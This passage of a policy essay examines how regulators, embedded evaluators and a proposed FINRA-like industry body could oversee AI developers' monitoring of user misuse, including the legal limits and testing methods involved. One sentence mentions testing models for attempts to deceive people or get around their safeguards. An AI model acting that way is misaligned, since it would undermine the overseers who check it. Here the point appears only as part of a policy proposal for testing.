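Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators station in banks. In November he proposed, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), making such evaluators part of federal law. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has started work. The team has six members, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish,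 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Embedded evaluators could see more of the monitoring system than anyone else outside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the idea. The consulting firm Accenture will test safeguards at Anthropic, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators may see or how they should report it.

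Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and too many friends at AI companies, and because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. The last objection is the most serious, since a bank has no such power over its supervisor. A law could fix this by making access compulsory and letting someone other than the developer choose the evaluator. In June, Anthropic itself proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*).

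State attorneys general probably come closest to examining how AI platforms treat users day to day. In June a coalition of them sent OpenAI a broad subpoena covering, among other things, data handling and effects on minors, according to PR Times' *Multiple U.S. State Attorneys General Launch Investigation into OpenAI* (2026). They can ask about almost anything that might break consumer protection law. But unlike inspectors, who can visit before a scandal, they usually act after one.

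| | Can it insist? | Monitoring system | Users' conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, at a stock exchange | Yes | Yes | Yes, every order |
| European Commission | Yes | Partly, for the gravest risks | No general access |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Yes | Partly, for the gravest risks | No general access |
| CAISI | No | Some safeguards, by invitation | No |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | No | Possibly | Unsettled |
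| State attorneys general | Yes, by subpoena | Yes, case by case | Limited by privacy law |

### Government requests for users' data

Police and other agencies can already get a particular user's conversations. OpenAI (2026) requires a search warrant or its equivalent to hand over the content of chats, and at least a subpoena or court order for details such as a name or payment record. The request must identify the account and the time period. OpenAI tells the user first, unless the law forbids it or a warning could be dangerous.

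The numbers are small but have grown quickly, as OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025 and its *Trust & transparency* page show.

| Requests received | Account details | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total rose from 71 to 794 in eighteen months, about elevenfold. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 209 of 309 requests, or about two-thirds, but to only one of the ten emergency requests. The report doesn't explain why the other requests led to no disclosure, though they could include defective requests and requests about accounts that didn't exist. National security demands are reported separately, and the law lets OpenAI give only a range, which was 0 to 249. Anthropic publishes its national security figures annually,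 with a one-year delay.

In early 2026, OpenAI sent about 160 reports of child sexual abuse material for every government request it received. On this kind of abuse, at least, the authorities learn far more from what the company finds itself than from their own requests.

A data request also can't replace an inspection, because it starts with a suspect. A detective who obtains one man's chats may discover that OpenAI ignored a clear threat, but she can't tell how many such threats it ignored.

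### When a company's search becomes the government's

Congress could order AI developers to search every conversation for violent plans and let inspectors check the results. That would be legally risky because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, which usually needs a warrant to read private messages. The amendment doesn't bind private companies, so a developer can search its own users' chats and tell the police what it finds. But it applies to a company that searches as the government's agent, and a developer following such an order might count as one.

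*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) shows how easily a private body can cross that line. Walter Ackerman sent an email with four images attached. Software at his email provider, AOL, matched the digital fingerprint of one image to known child sexual abuse material. AOL closed his account and forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four images.

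Judge Neil Gorsuch held for the appeals court that the Center, although a private non-profit, counted as part of the government, or at least as its agent. Federal law gave it special duties and powers, including receiving the reports that companies had to make. The analyst had also gone further than AOL, whose software had matched one image but whose staff had not opened the email or seen the other three. The analyst had therefore carried out a new search, which the Fourth Amendment covered. Ackerman's conviction survived because the courts later decided that the analyst had acted in good faith.

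AOL chose to scan its users' email, and courts have generally treated voluntary scanning as a private search rather than a government one. A law requiring the scanning would make that much harder to argue. Suppose a developer searches chats because Congress requires it and finds a man planning a shooting. At his trial, he could argue that the government had searched his private writing without a warrant. A judge might then exclude the chats, making him harder to convict even though the search had helped the police stop him.

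The government could respond by citing *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). The Supreme Court held that drug tests which railways carried out under federal rules were government searches, including tests that the rules authorised but did not require. It upheld the tests because the danger to passengers justified testing without a warrant. A court might likewise allow warrantless searches for planned shootings. But train crews work in a heavily regulated industry, whereas ChatGPT's users are the general public, so it is far from certain that the precedent would apply.

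Exchanges have mostly avoided this problem. Traders send orders to an exchange for it to act on, so they can hardly claim the orders were secret. Brokers have made a related argument, that NASD acted for the government when it demanded interviews with them, but a federal appeals court rejected it in 2002.

Pressure short of an order could cause trouble too, because a regulator that fined developers for catching fewer than 90 per cent of violent users would in practice be telling them to search. It seems safer to let each developer decide what to look for, make it publish that decision, and punish it if its system doesn't do what the developer claims. The weakness is that a developer could promise very little, so publicity, lawsuits and large customers would have to supply the pressure that the regulator couldn't.

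Companies also have rights that limit inspections. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels could not first contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker. A regulator that claimed a right like the SEC's to read chat logs "at any time" would probably lose a similar case. A demand for error rates and staffing figures is much easier to defend, especially if the developer can challenge it before complying.

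### Testing the system without reading everyone's chats

An inspector can detect some kinds of error by checking a random sample of decisions, though this works better for some errors than others. In the earlier example of 100 million users, if the developer banned everyone left after the second review, a sample of 100 bans would contain about 70 mistakes, enough to show that something was wrong.

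Wrongly dismissed alerts are harder to find. In the same example, reviewers dismissed about 98,000 alerts, of which 95 were real, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one real alert. The detector also never flagged 50 people who were planning harm. An inspector who read the chats of 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged users would have about a 1 in 200 chance of finding any of them, and would invade the privacy of nearly 10,000 innocent people. Sampling the conversations that scored just below the cut-off would work better.

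Planted cases are the best way to measure what the system misses. The inspector's staff open ordinary accounts, pay with ordinary cards, and follow scripts over several weeks. Some pose as fraudsters, and others as novelists, nurses or security researchers whose messages sound alarming but are harmless. Without the harmless cases, a system that flagged everyone would get a perfect score. If the developer catches 80 of 100 fraudsters, the true detection rate for frauds like these is probably between 71 and 87 per cent. The inspector also learns how long each alert waited before a person read it. Congressional investigators used this method on the government itself in 2014, when they applied for subsidised health insurance under 12 false identities and got coverage for 11.

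The developer must not be able to recognise the test accounts. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted, and a developer could similarly give suspected testers extra attention. But somebody has to know which accounts are fake, or the police may raid a tester's home. One solution is for someone outside the monitoring team to hold a sealed list of test accounts, which the company checks just before it calls the police. Some tests will remain off limits. Inspectors should not upload real images of child abuse, for example, so they need to test that part of the system with harmless files whose fingerprints the developer has added to its detection list.

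A third method is to rerun old cases, as an exchange can with Coscia's orders. An AI inspector could keep a secret collection of invented conversations, modelled on confirmed misuse, and run them through each new version of a classifier on the developer's own computers. The developer would learn its score but not see the conversations. The test could be repeated every month at little expense and would quickly show if an update had made the classifier worse, though it can only test for misuse that someone has already thought of.

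Regular statistical reports would cover the time between inspections. A developer could report its alerts, dismissals, bans, successful appeals and police referrals for each kind of misuse, along with the number of reviewers and the typical wait. The regulator would have to define every term, or the companies' figures would not be comparable. The regulator should also get the cut-offs but keep them secret, for the same reason exchanges do. Customers with zero data retention need a separate line because an inspector can't sample their cases without stored conversations, and planted accounts may be the only way to test them.

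Sampling still requires someone to read a few real conversations, and under *Ackerman* it matters who reads them. A private auditor may not solve the problem, because the Center was private too. The reader should see the text without the user's name, and the law should bar prosecutors from using anything she finds. If she finds what looks like a planned murder, she should send it back at once to the developer, which already knows who the user is and can call the police under the same emergency rule that applies to any other chat.

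## Proposals for an industry body over AI developers

American agencies can generally inspect an exchange's files but not an AI developer's. In 2026 several people proposed filling part of this gap with an industry body modelled on FINRA, which brokerage firms must join and fund. The new body would police AI companies, which would continue to police their users.

In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (April 2026), Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, argued that a company that tests a model for longer releases it later and loses customers to its competitors. The law could prevent this, Thomas argued, by making every leading developer join one body and follow the same rules.

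In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) took up the idea and named the body a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. On July 14, Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House chief of staff was reviewing.

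The companies had reasons to want a more predictable system. In June, export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had significantly changed one of its models before release at the government's request, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, both called the Hassabis plan thoughtful. David Sacks, who usually opposes technology regulation, thought it better than direct government regulation (Kahn, *A FINRA for AI?*, 2026).

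### Four designs

At the end of July, Thomas published a more detailed design in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). The table compares it with the other three.

| | Thomas, July | Google | Hassabis | Bessent plan, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations; foreign firms obey but can't vote | Developers of frontier models, at first by the same measure | Labs whose models pass set benchmarks, from any country | Not reported |
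| Board | Independent majority; members elect the industry seats | Independent directors and industry | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not reported |
| Funding | Levy on computing providers | Industry | Mostly industry | Unclear |
| Supervisor | New agency built from CAISI | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another | Federal, unnamed | SEC, role unclear |
| Rule approval | Supervisor approves every rule and can write its own | Government veto | Not specified | Not reported |
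| Sanctions | Extra tests or monitoring; supervisor handles suspensions and large fines | Not specified | None at first; later, no US release without a pass | Not reported |

Thomas had changed his mind on some of this since April, when he wanted to give each company a board seat and charge the labs fees. With about a dozen members, one large company might have supplied a third of the budget and could have threatened to fight any increase. Computing providers would pass a levy on to their customers, which would spread the cost over everyone who uses the machines, including people who run foreign or open-weight models.

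The proposed rule-making process is designed to keep members from writing one set of rules and never updating it. The supervising agency could ask for a rule on, say, how long to keep flagged conversations, and set a deadline. If the response was inadequate, the agency could write the rule itself. This combines the federal energy regulator's power to order the electricity industry's body to propose a standard with the SEC's power to rewrite an SRO's rules.

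The choice of supervisor is harder. The SEC knows more than any other agency about overseeing SROs, but Thomas points out that it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, has more of that expertise, but its director resigned in July after about three months.

### Where the plan stood in December 2026

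Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year. By December 5 nobody had set one up, and neither Congress nor the president had ordered it.

The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that administration officials had circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for the leading AI developers. By August 28 progress had reportedly stopped (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*). A month later the White House instead announced a voluntary accord with six companies, which President Trump called "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

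The idea returned within days. In early October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton used to chair the SEC (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*), so he has supervised FINRA. Bessent is also a member (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton may let industry leaders set up an SRO for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

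The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can't make a company join anything. Its 120-day term began on October 16 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*) and ends on February 13, 2027. Clayton told CNBC that recommendations would come soon but wouldn't commit to a date, according to Yang Chen of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

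Others have started on rival arrangements. In November California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI labs, and Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).

Thomas thinks a voluntary version could start without Congress. The president could sponsor an agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which can protect such agreements from antitrust law. Federal agencies could then buy AI only from companies that followed the body's standards. That might bring in companies that want government contracts, but it would do little about those that don't.

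### Licensed private certifiers

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government license private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer that chose to join one and met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over what its customers did with its models. If a certifier grew lax, the government could revoke its licence.

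Thomas describes a version in which, if one member lapses, the certifier can lose its licence and all its members can lose their legal protection. Members would then have a reason to avoid a certifier that tolerated carelessness. He objects that this works only if each certifier has enough members to put pressure on one another, and that requiring a minimum number would more or less recreate an SRO. A California bill, SB 813, would also license private verifiers and offer legal benefits to participating companies. Thomas mainly objects that participation is voluntary, so a company could still compete by spending less on safety.

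With several certifiers instead of a single body, a bad rule wouldn't bind the whole industry. But developers could choose the most lenient certifier. If one certifier expected a company to employ 60 people to review alerts and another expected 20, choosing the second would save 40 salaries a year, and the stricter certifier would lose business. The government could withdraw the lenient certifier's licence, but it would have to notice the difference before something went wrong.

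Ball's plan addresses user misuse more directly than most, because misuse is what the legal protection covers. A certifier would therefore have good reason to check whether a developer monitored its customers properly. If it checked only the model, the plan would serve the public badly, because it could remove one of the few outside pressures on developers to monitor well, lawsuits like British Columbia's over Tumbler Ridge, without replacing it with an inspection.

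### Most of the plans stop at release

Hassabis wants labs to give the body their models up to 30 days before release so it can test them for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology. He also mentions attempts by a model to deceive people or get around its safeguards. After release, labs would work with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities. He doesn't discuss who reviews alerts about users, or what happens to someone who wrongly loses an account.

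Google explicitly limits its proposed FARO to national security risks from the most advanced models, and leaves chatbots and other everyday uses to existing law, with some changes. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is thereby helping to decide what counts as an AI problem. Much of the misuse described earlier would fall outside the FARO's scope, since neither the operator of the 20 dating apps nor the Cambodian scammers needed a model that could design a virus.

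Google's proposed audits would also be poorly suited to checking how a developer monitors users. At first, auditors would check once a year whether a company had followed its own published safety framework. They would work from a predefined set of documents, so they couldn't choose which dismissed alerts to examine and would learn little about whether staff were right to dismiss them. The company could respond to problems before the auditors finished their report, and the final version would go to the FARO in confidence. Walker (2026), announcing the paper in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, called the audits voluntary.

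Thomas is the main exception. His examiners would audit developers' practices at every stage, including "post-deployment monitoring", and could order stricter monitoring at a company that kept breaking the rules. He doesn't say what the examiners would look for. Because he limits the body to catastrophic risks, they could ask how well a company catches people who want help with a nerve agent, but probably not how it handles stalkers.

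### What a common body could do about users

The most useful common rules would probably cover procedure and leave the content of usage policies to each company. The body could require every member to keep flagged conversations for at least two years, record why staff dismissed a serious alert, and check customers' identities before offering powerful hacking tools. One company can't easily require identity checks alone, because impatient customers will go to a competitor that doesn't. A shared list of forbidden questions would copy any mistake across the industry. If the list wrongly barred a toxicologist's question, every company would refuse her.

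Shared definitions of cases would make the companies' figures comparable. At present OpenAI counts a warning as a suspension, while Anthropic counts bans. Even with shared definitions, the companies' reviewers might apply them differently. To test this, the body could invent 200 conversations and ask each member's reviewers to sort them by whether they deserve no action, a warning, a ban or a call to the police. If one company would call the police about 40 of them and another about 5, both would need to explain the difference. The exercise would need no real user's data, and developers could use published examples to show customers what kinds of conversation lead to each response.

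Examiners could then do the inspections that regulators can't yet do, using planted accounts and samples of closed alerts. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, so five examiners for each of twelve members would cost $60 million. A levy of 0.06 per cent on $100 billion of companies' computing spending would cover this. Because the examiners would see all the large developers, they might also notice that three companies had each banned a few accounts from the same fraud network, which none of them could recognise alone.

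Outside appeals would help individual users most directly. FINRA runs an arbitration service in which brokers must take part if an investor brings a claim against them. A similar service for banned AI users could be much simpler. About 356,000 appeals to Anthropic failed in the first half of 2026. If 5 per cent of those had gone to an outside reviewer, and each had taken half an hour, ten full-time staff could have handled them all. The reviewer would need the user's permission to read the conversation, and the power to order the company to restore the account or at least explain its refusal in writing.

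The body could also run the shared list of codes for banned users suggested earlier. Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for safety coordination. The exception should still let each company decide whom to ban.

### FINRA's own record

FINRA handled the two largest frauds of its early years badly. Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money, from a firm whose brokerage business FINRA and its predecessor had inspected for years. Allen Stanford's firm sold investors about $7 billion of certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua. Both frauds collapsed in the winter of 2008 to 2009, and a committee of FINRA's board then reviewed what FINRA's examiners had missed.

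The committee reported in September 2009 that staff had received credible warnings about Stanford from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. They didn't pursue the possible fraud partly because they were unsure whether an offshore bank's certificates were securities, and so whether FINRA had any authority over them. Madoff's fraud was in his investment advisory business, which FINRA didn't regulate, but the committee thought FINRA's examiners should have followed up some facts they had come across. FINRA later created an office for whistleblowers and another to detect fraud.

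In both cases, part of the fraud fell outside what examiners thought was their remit. An AI body set up to test models before release would have the same weakness. Its staff might hear that a developer was ignoring thousands of reports about scammers and correctly conclude that the body had no responsibility for scams.

The SEC's failures were at least as bad. Its inspector general found that it had received six substantive complaints about Madoff over sixteen years, and that its Fort Worth office had suspected since 1997 that Stanford was running a Ponzi scheme. The two cases show that an SRO can miss an enormous fraud, but they are weak evidence that a government agency would do better on its own.

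Critics can also point to FINRA's more routine work. In its first year with the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", FINRA labelled none, although SLCG, a consulting firm that advises on securities lawsuits, thought at least 13 deserved it. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply.

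In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Egan, Matvos and Seru used FINRA's public records to study individual brokers and advisers. They found that about 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, and that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Many past offenders had found jobs at other firms. That is a poor result for a regulator that can bar people from the industry. But the study was possible only because FINRA publishes disciplinary records, and nobody can do a comparable study of AI developers.

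### A dozen unequal members

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen, including some of the richest companies in the world. Expelling one small brokerage barely affects the market, but suspending OpenAI would disrupt hundreds of millions of people, and both the body and the company would know that the threat was hard to carry out.

Thomas replies that a small membership is easier to watch, since a fraudster can hide among thousands of brokers but not among twelve AI labs. He also expects members to want strict enforcement against their rivals. That seems right when a rule costs one company more than the others, but rivalry doesn't protect rules that cost them all about the same. Every member would save money by weakening a duty to answer appeals within a week, for example. The members also aren't fully independent of one another, since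 Google has invested in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI. Thomas thinks independent governors are needed partly to stop such companies from voting as a bloc.

Independent governors are also his main defence against capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independent ones. This should keep out people the industry can't respect, but it also gives the industry a veto over its own supervisors. FINRA's current attempt to end its public majority shows that even a good board structure may not last, so Congress should write the majority into law.

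The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding to the way companies paid the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes using only money from outside the industry to define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and letting AI companies pay for shared testing equipment. The same division would suit user monitoring well. A neutral body could decide what counts as a missed threat, and the companies could pay for the planted accounts.

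Incumbents might also use the rules to keep newcomers out. Thomas thinks the danger is small because a company that can spend billions of dollars on computing can afford to comply. This argument is convincing for rules on testing models, but less so for rules on policing users. A start-up that offers somebody else's open-weight model to the public may have ten employees and a million users. If the body exempts it, users banned from other platforms will go there, but if it has to meet OpenAI's standards, it may close. The body could instead base each company's duties on how many users it has and how dangerous its tools are.

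A membership test based on training computation would not cover this start-up, because it does not train models. Thomas would leave open-weight models to the supervising agency, which could keep a register of approved ones. Google accepts the 10^26 threshold only as a placeholder, because computation is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

### How much a private body may punish

The US Constitution limits the power Congress can give a private body. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, such a body may help a government agency but may not exercise government power without that agency's supervision. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, the court applied the doctrine to punishment, stopping FINRA from expelling Alpine, a Utah brokerage firm, before the SEC could review the decision. FINRA had accused Alpine of ignoring an order to stop certain practices.

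The appeals court thought Alpine was likely to win its argument about expulsion, but let the rest of FINRA's proceeding continue. One of the three judges would have stopped the whole proceeding, because he thought FINRA was using executive power that belonged to the government. The decision was preliminary, but it suggests that an AI body shouldn't be able to force a model off the market on its own authority. Thomas's July design avoids this by leaving long suspensions and large fines to the supervising agency.

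Courts have applied the same doctrine to horse racing. In 2020, Congress created a private authority to regulate the sport under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A federal appeals court struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC couldn't rewrite the authority's rules, so Congress gave it that power. In 2024, the same court accepted the authority's rule-making role but rejected its enforcement role, because it could investigate and punish people with too little involvement from the FTC. Two other appeals courts upheld the law, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to reconsider the question.

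Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, addresses the problem for AI in *Move Fast and Delegate Things*. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he starts from the view that the government can't detect the gravest risks or judge whether the labs' precautions are good enough. That inability is the usual reason for using a private body, but it also makes the legal problem worse, because an agency that can't judge the work itself may approve whatever the body sends it. A court could then question whether the agency is really supervising the body.

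These limits mostly concern the body's power over companies. A developer that closes a user's account under its own terms isn't using government power. But if a government-approved rule required every developer to ban a certain kind of user, the ban would look much more like government action. A government-approved rule about what people may ask a chatbot could also violate their right to free speech. A body that hears appeals and inspects procedures faces less legal risk than one that decides whom to ban.

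### Self-regulation with a government behind it

Libertarians, including the Cato Institute, worry that the government would gradually take over a FINRA for AI. The history of the exchanges supports this objection, since Congress greatly tightened the SEC's control over them in 1975. After *Alpine*, a new body might have to start with close government control to be lawful. Cato's writers aren't against all industry standards. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the voluntary White House accord a positive step in many ways but thought it left important questions open.

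Government control is a bigger worry for chatbots than for share trading because administrations care what people read and say. Thomas notes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervisor will follow the party in power. He would bar the supervisor from editing rules outside a fixed list of subjects, require it to give reasons, and let courts review its decisions. He would also protect the industry body's board from dismissal by the president, though courts might strike down that protection if they came to see the board as part of the government.

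Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, makes the opposite criticism. In a September 2026 essay on the lessons of financial crises for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, he argues that SROs may play a limited role in governing AI but cannot replace public oversight. Wheeler reaches a similar conclusion in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood why Hassabis would begin with voluntary tests but wanted a precise timetable for making them compulsory.

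Steele's position fits the evidence from FINRA best. FINRA works under a securities law that Congress passed before FINRA's predecessor existed, and a government agency can overrule it, inspect it or bring the case itself. The White House accord contains the industry's promises but has no such law or agency behind it. An industry body could reasonably write technical standards and hear users' appeals. But elected lawmakers should decide when a company must report a user to the police and how long it may keep private conversations, because those decisions affect people who have no seat on the board and may never have used the product.
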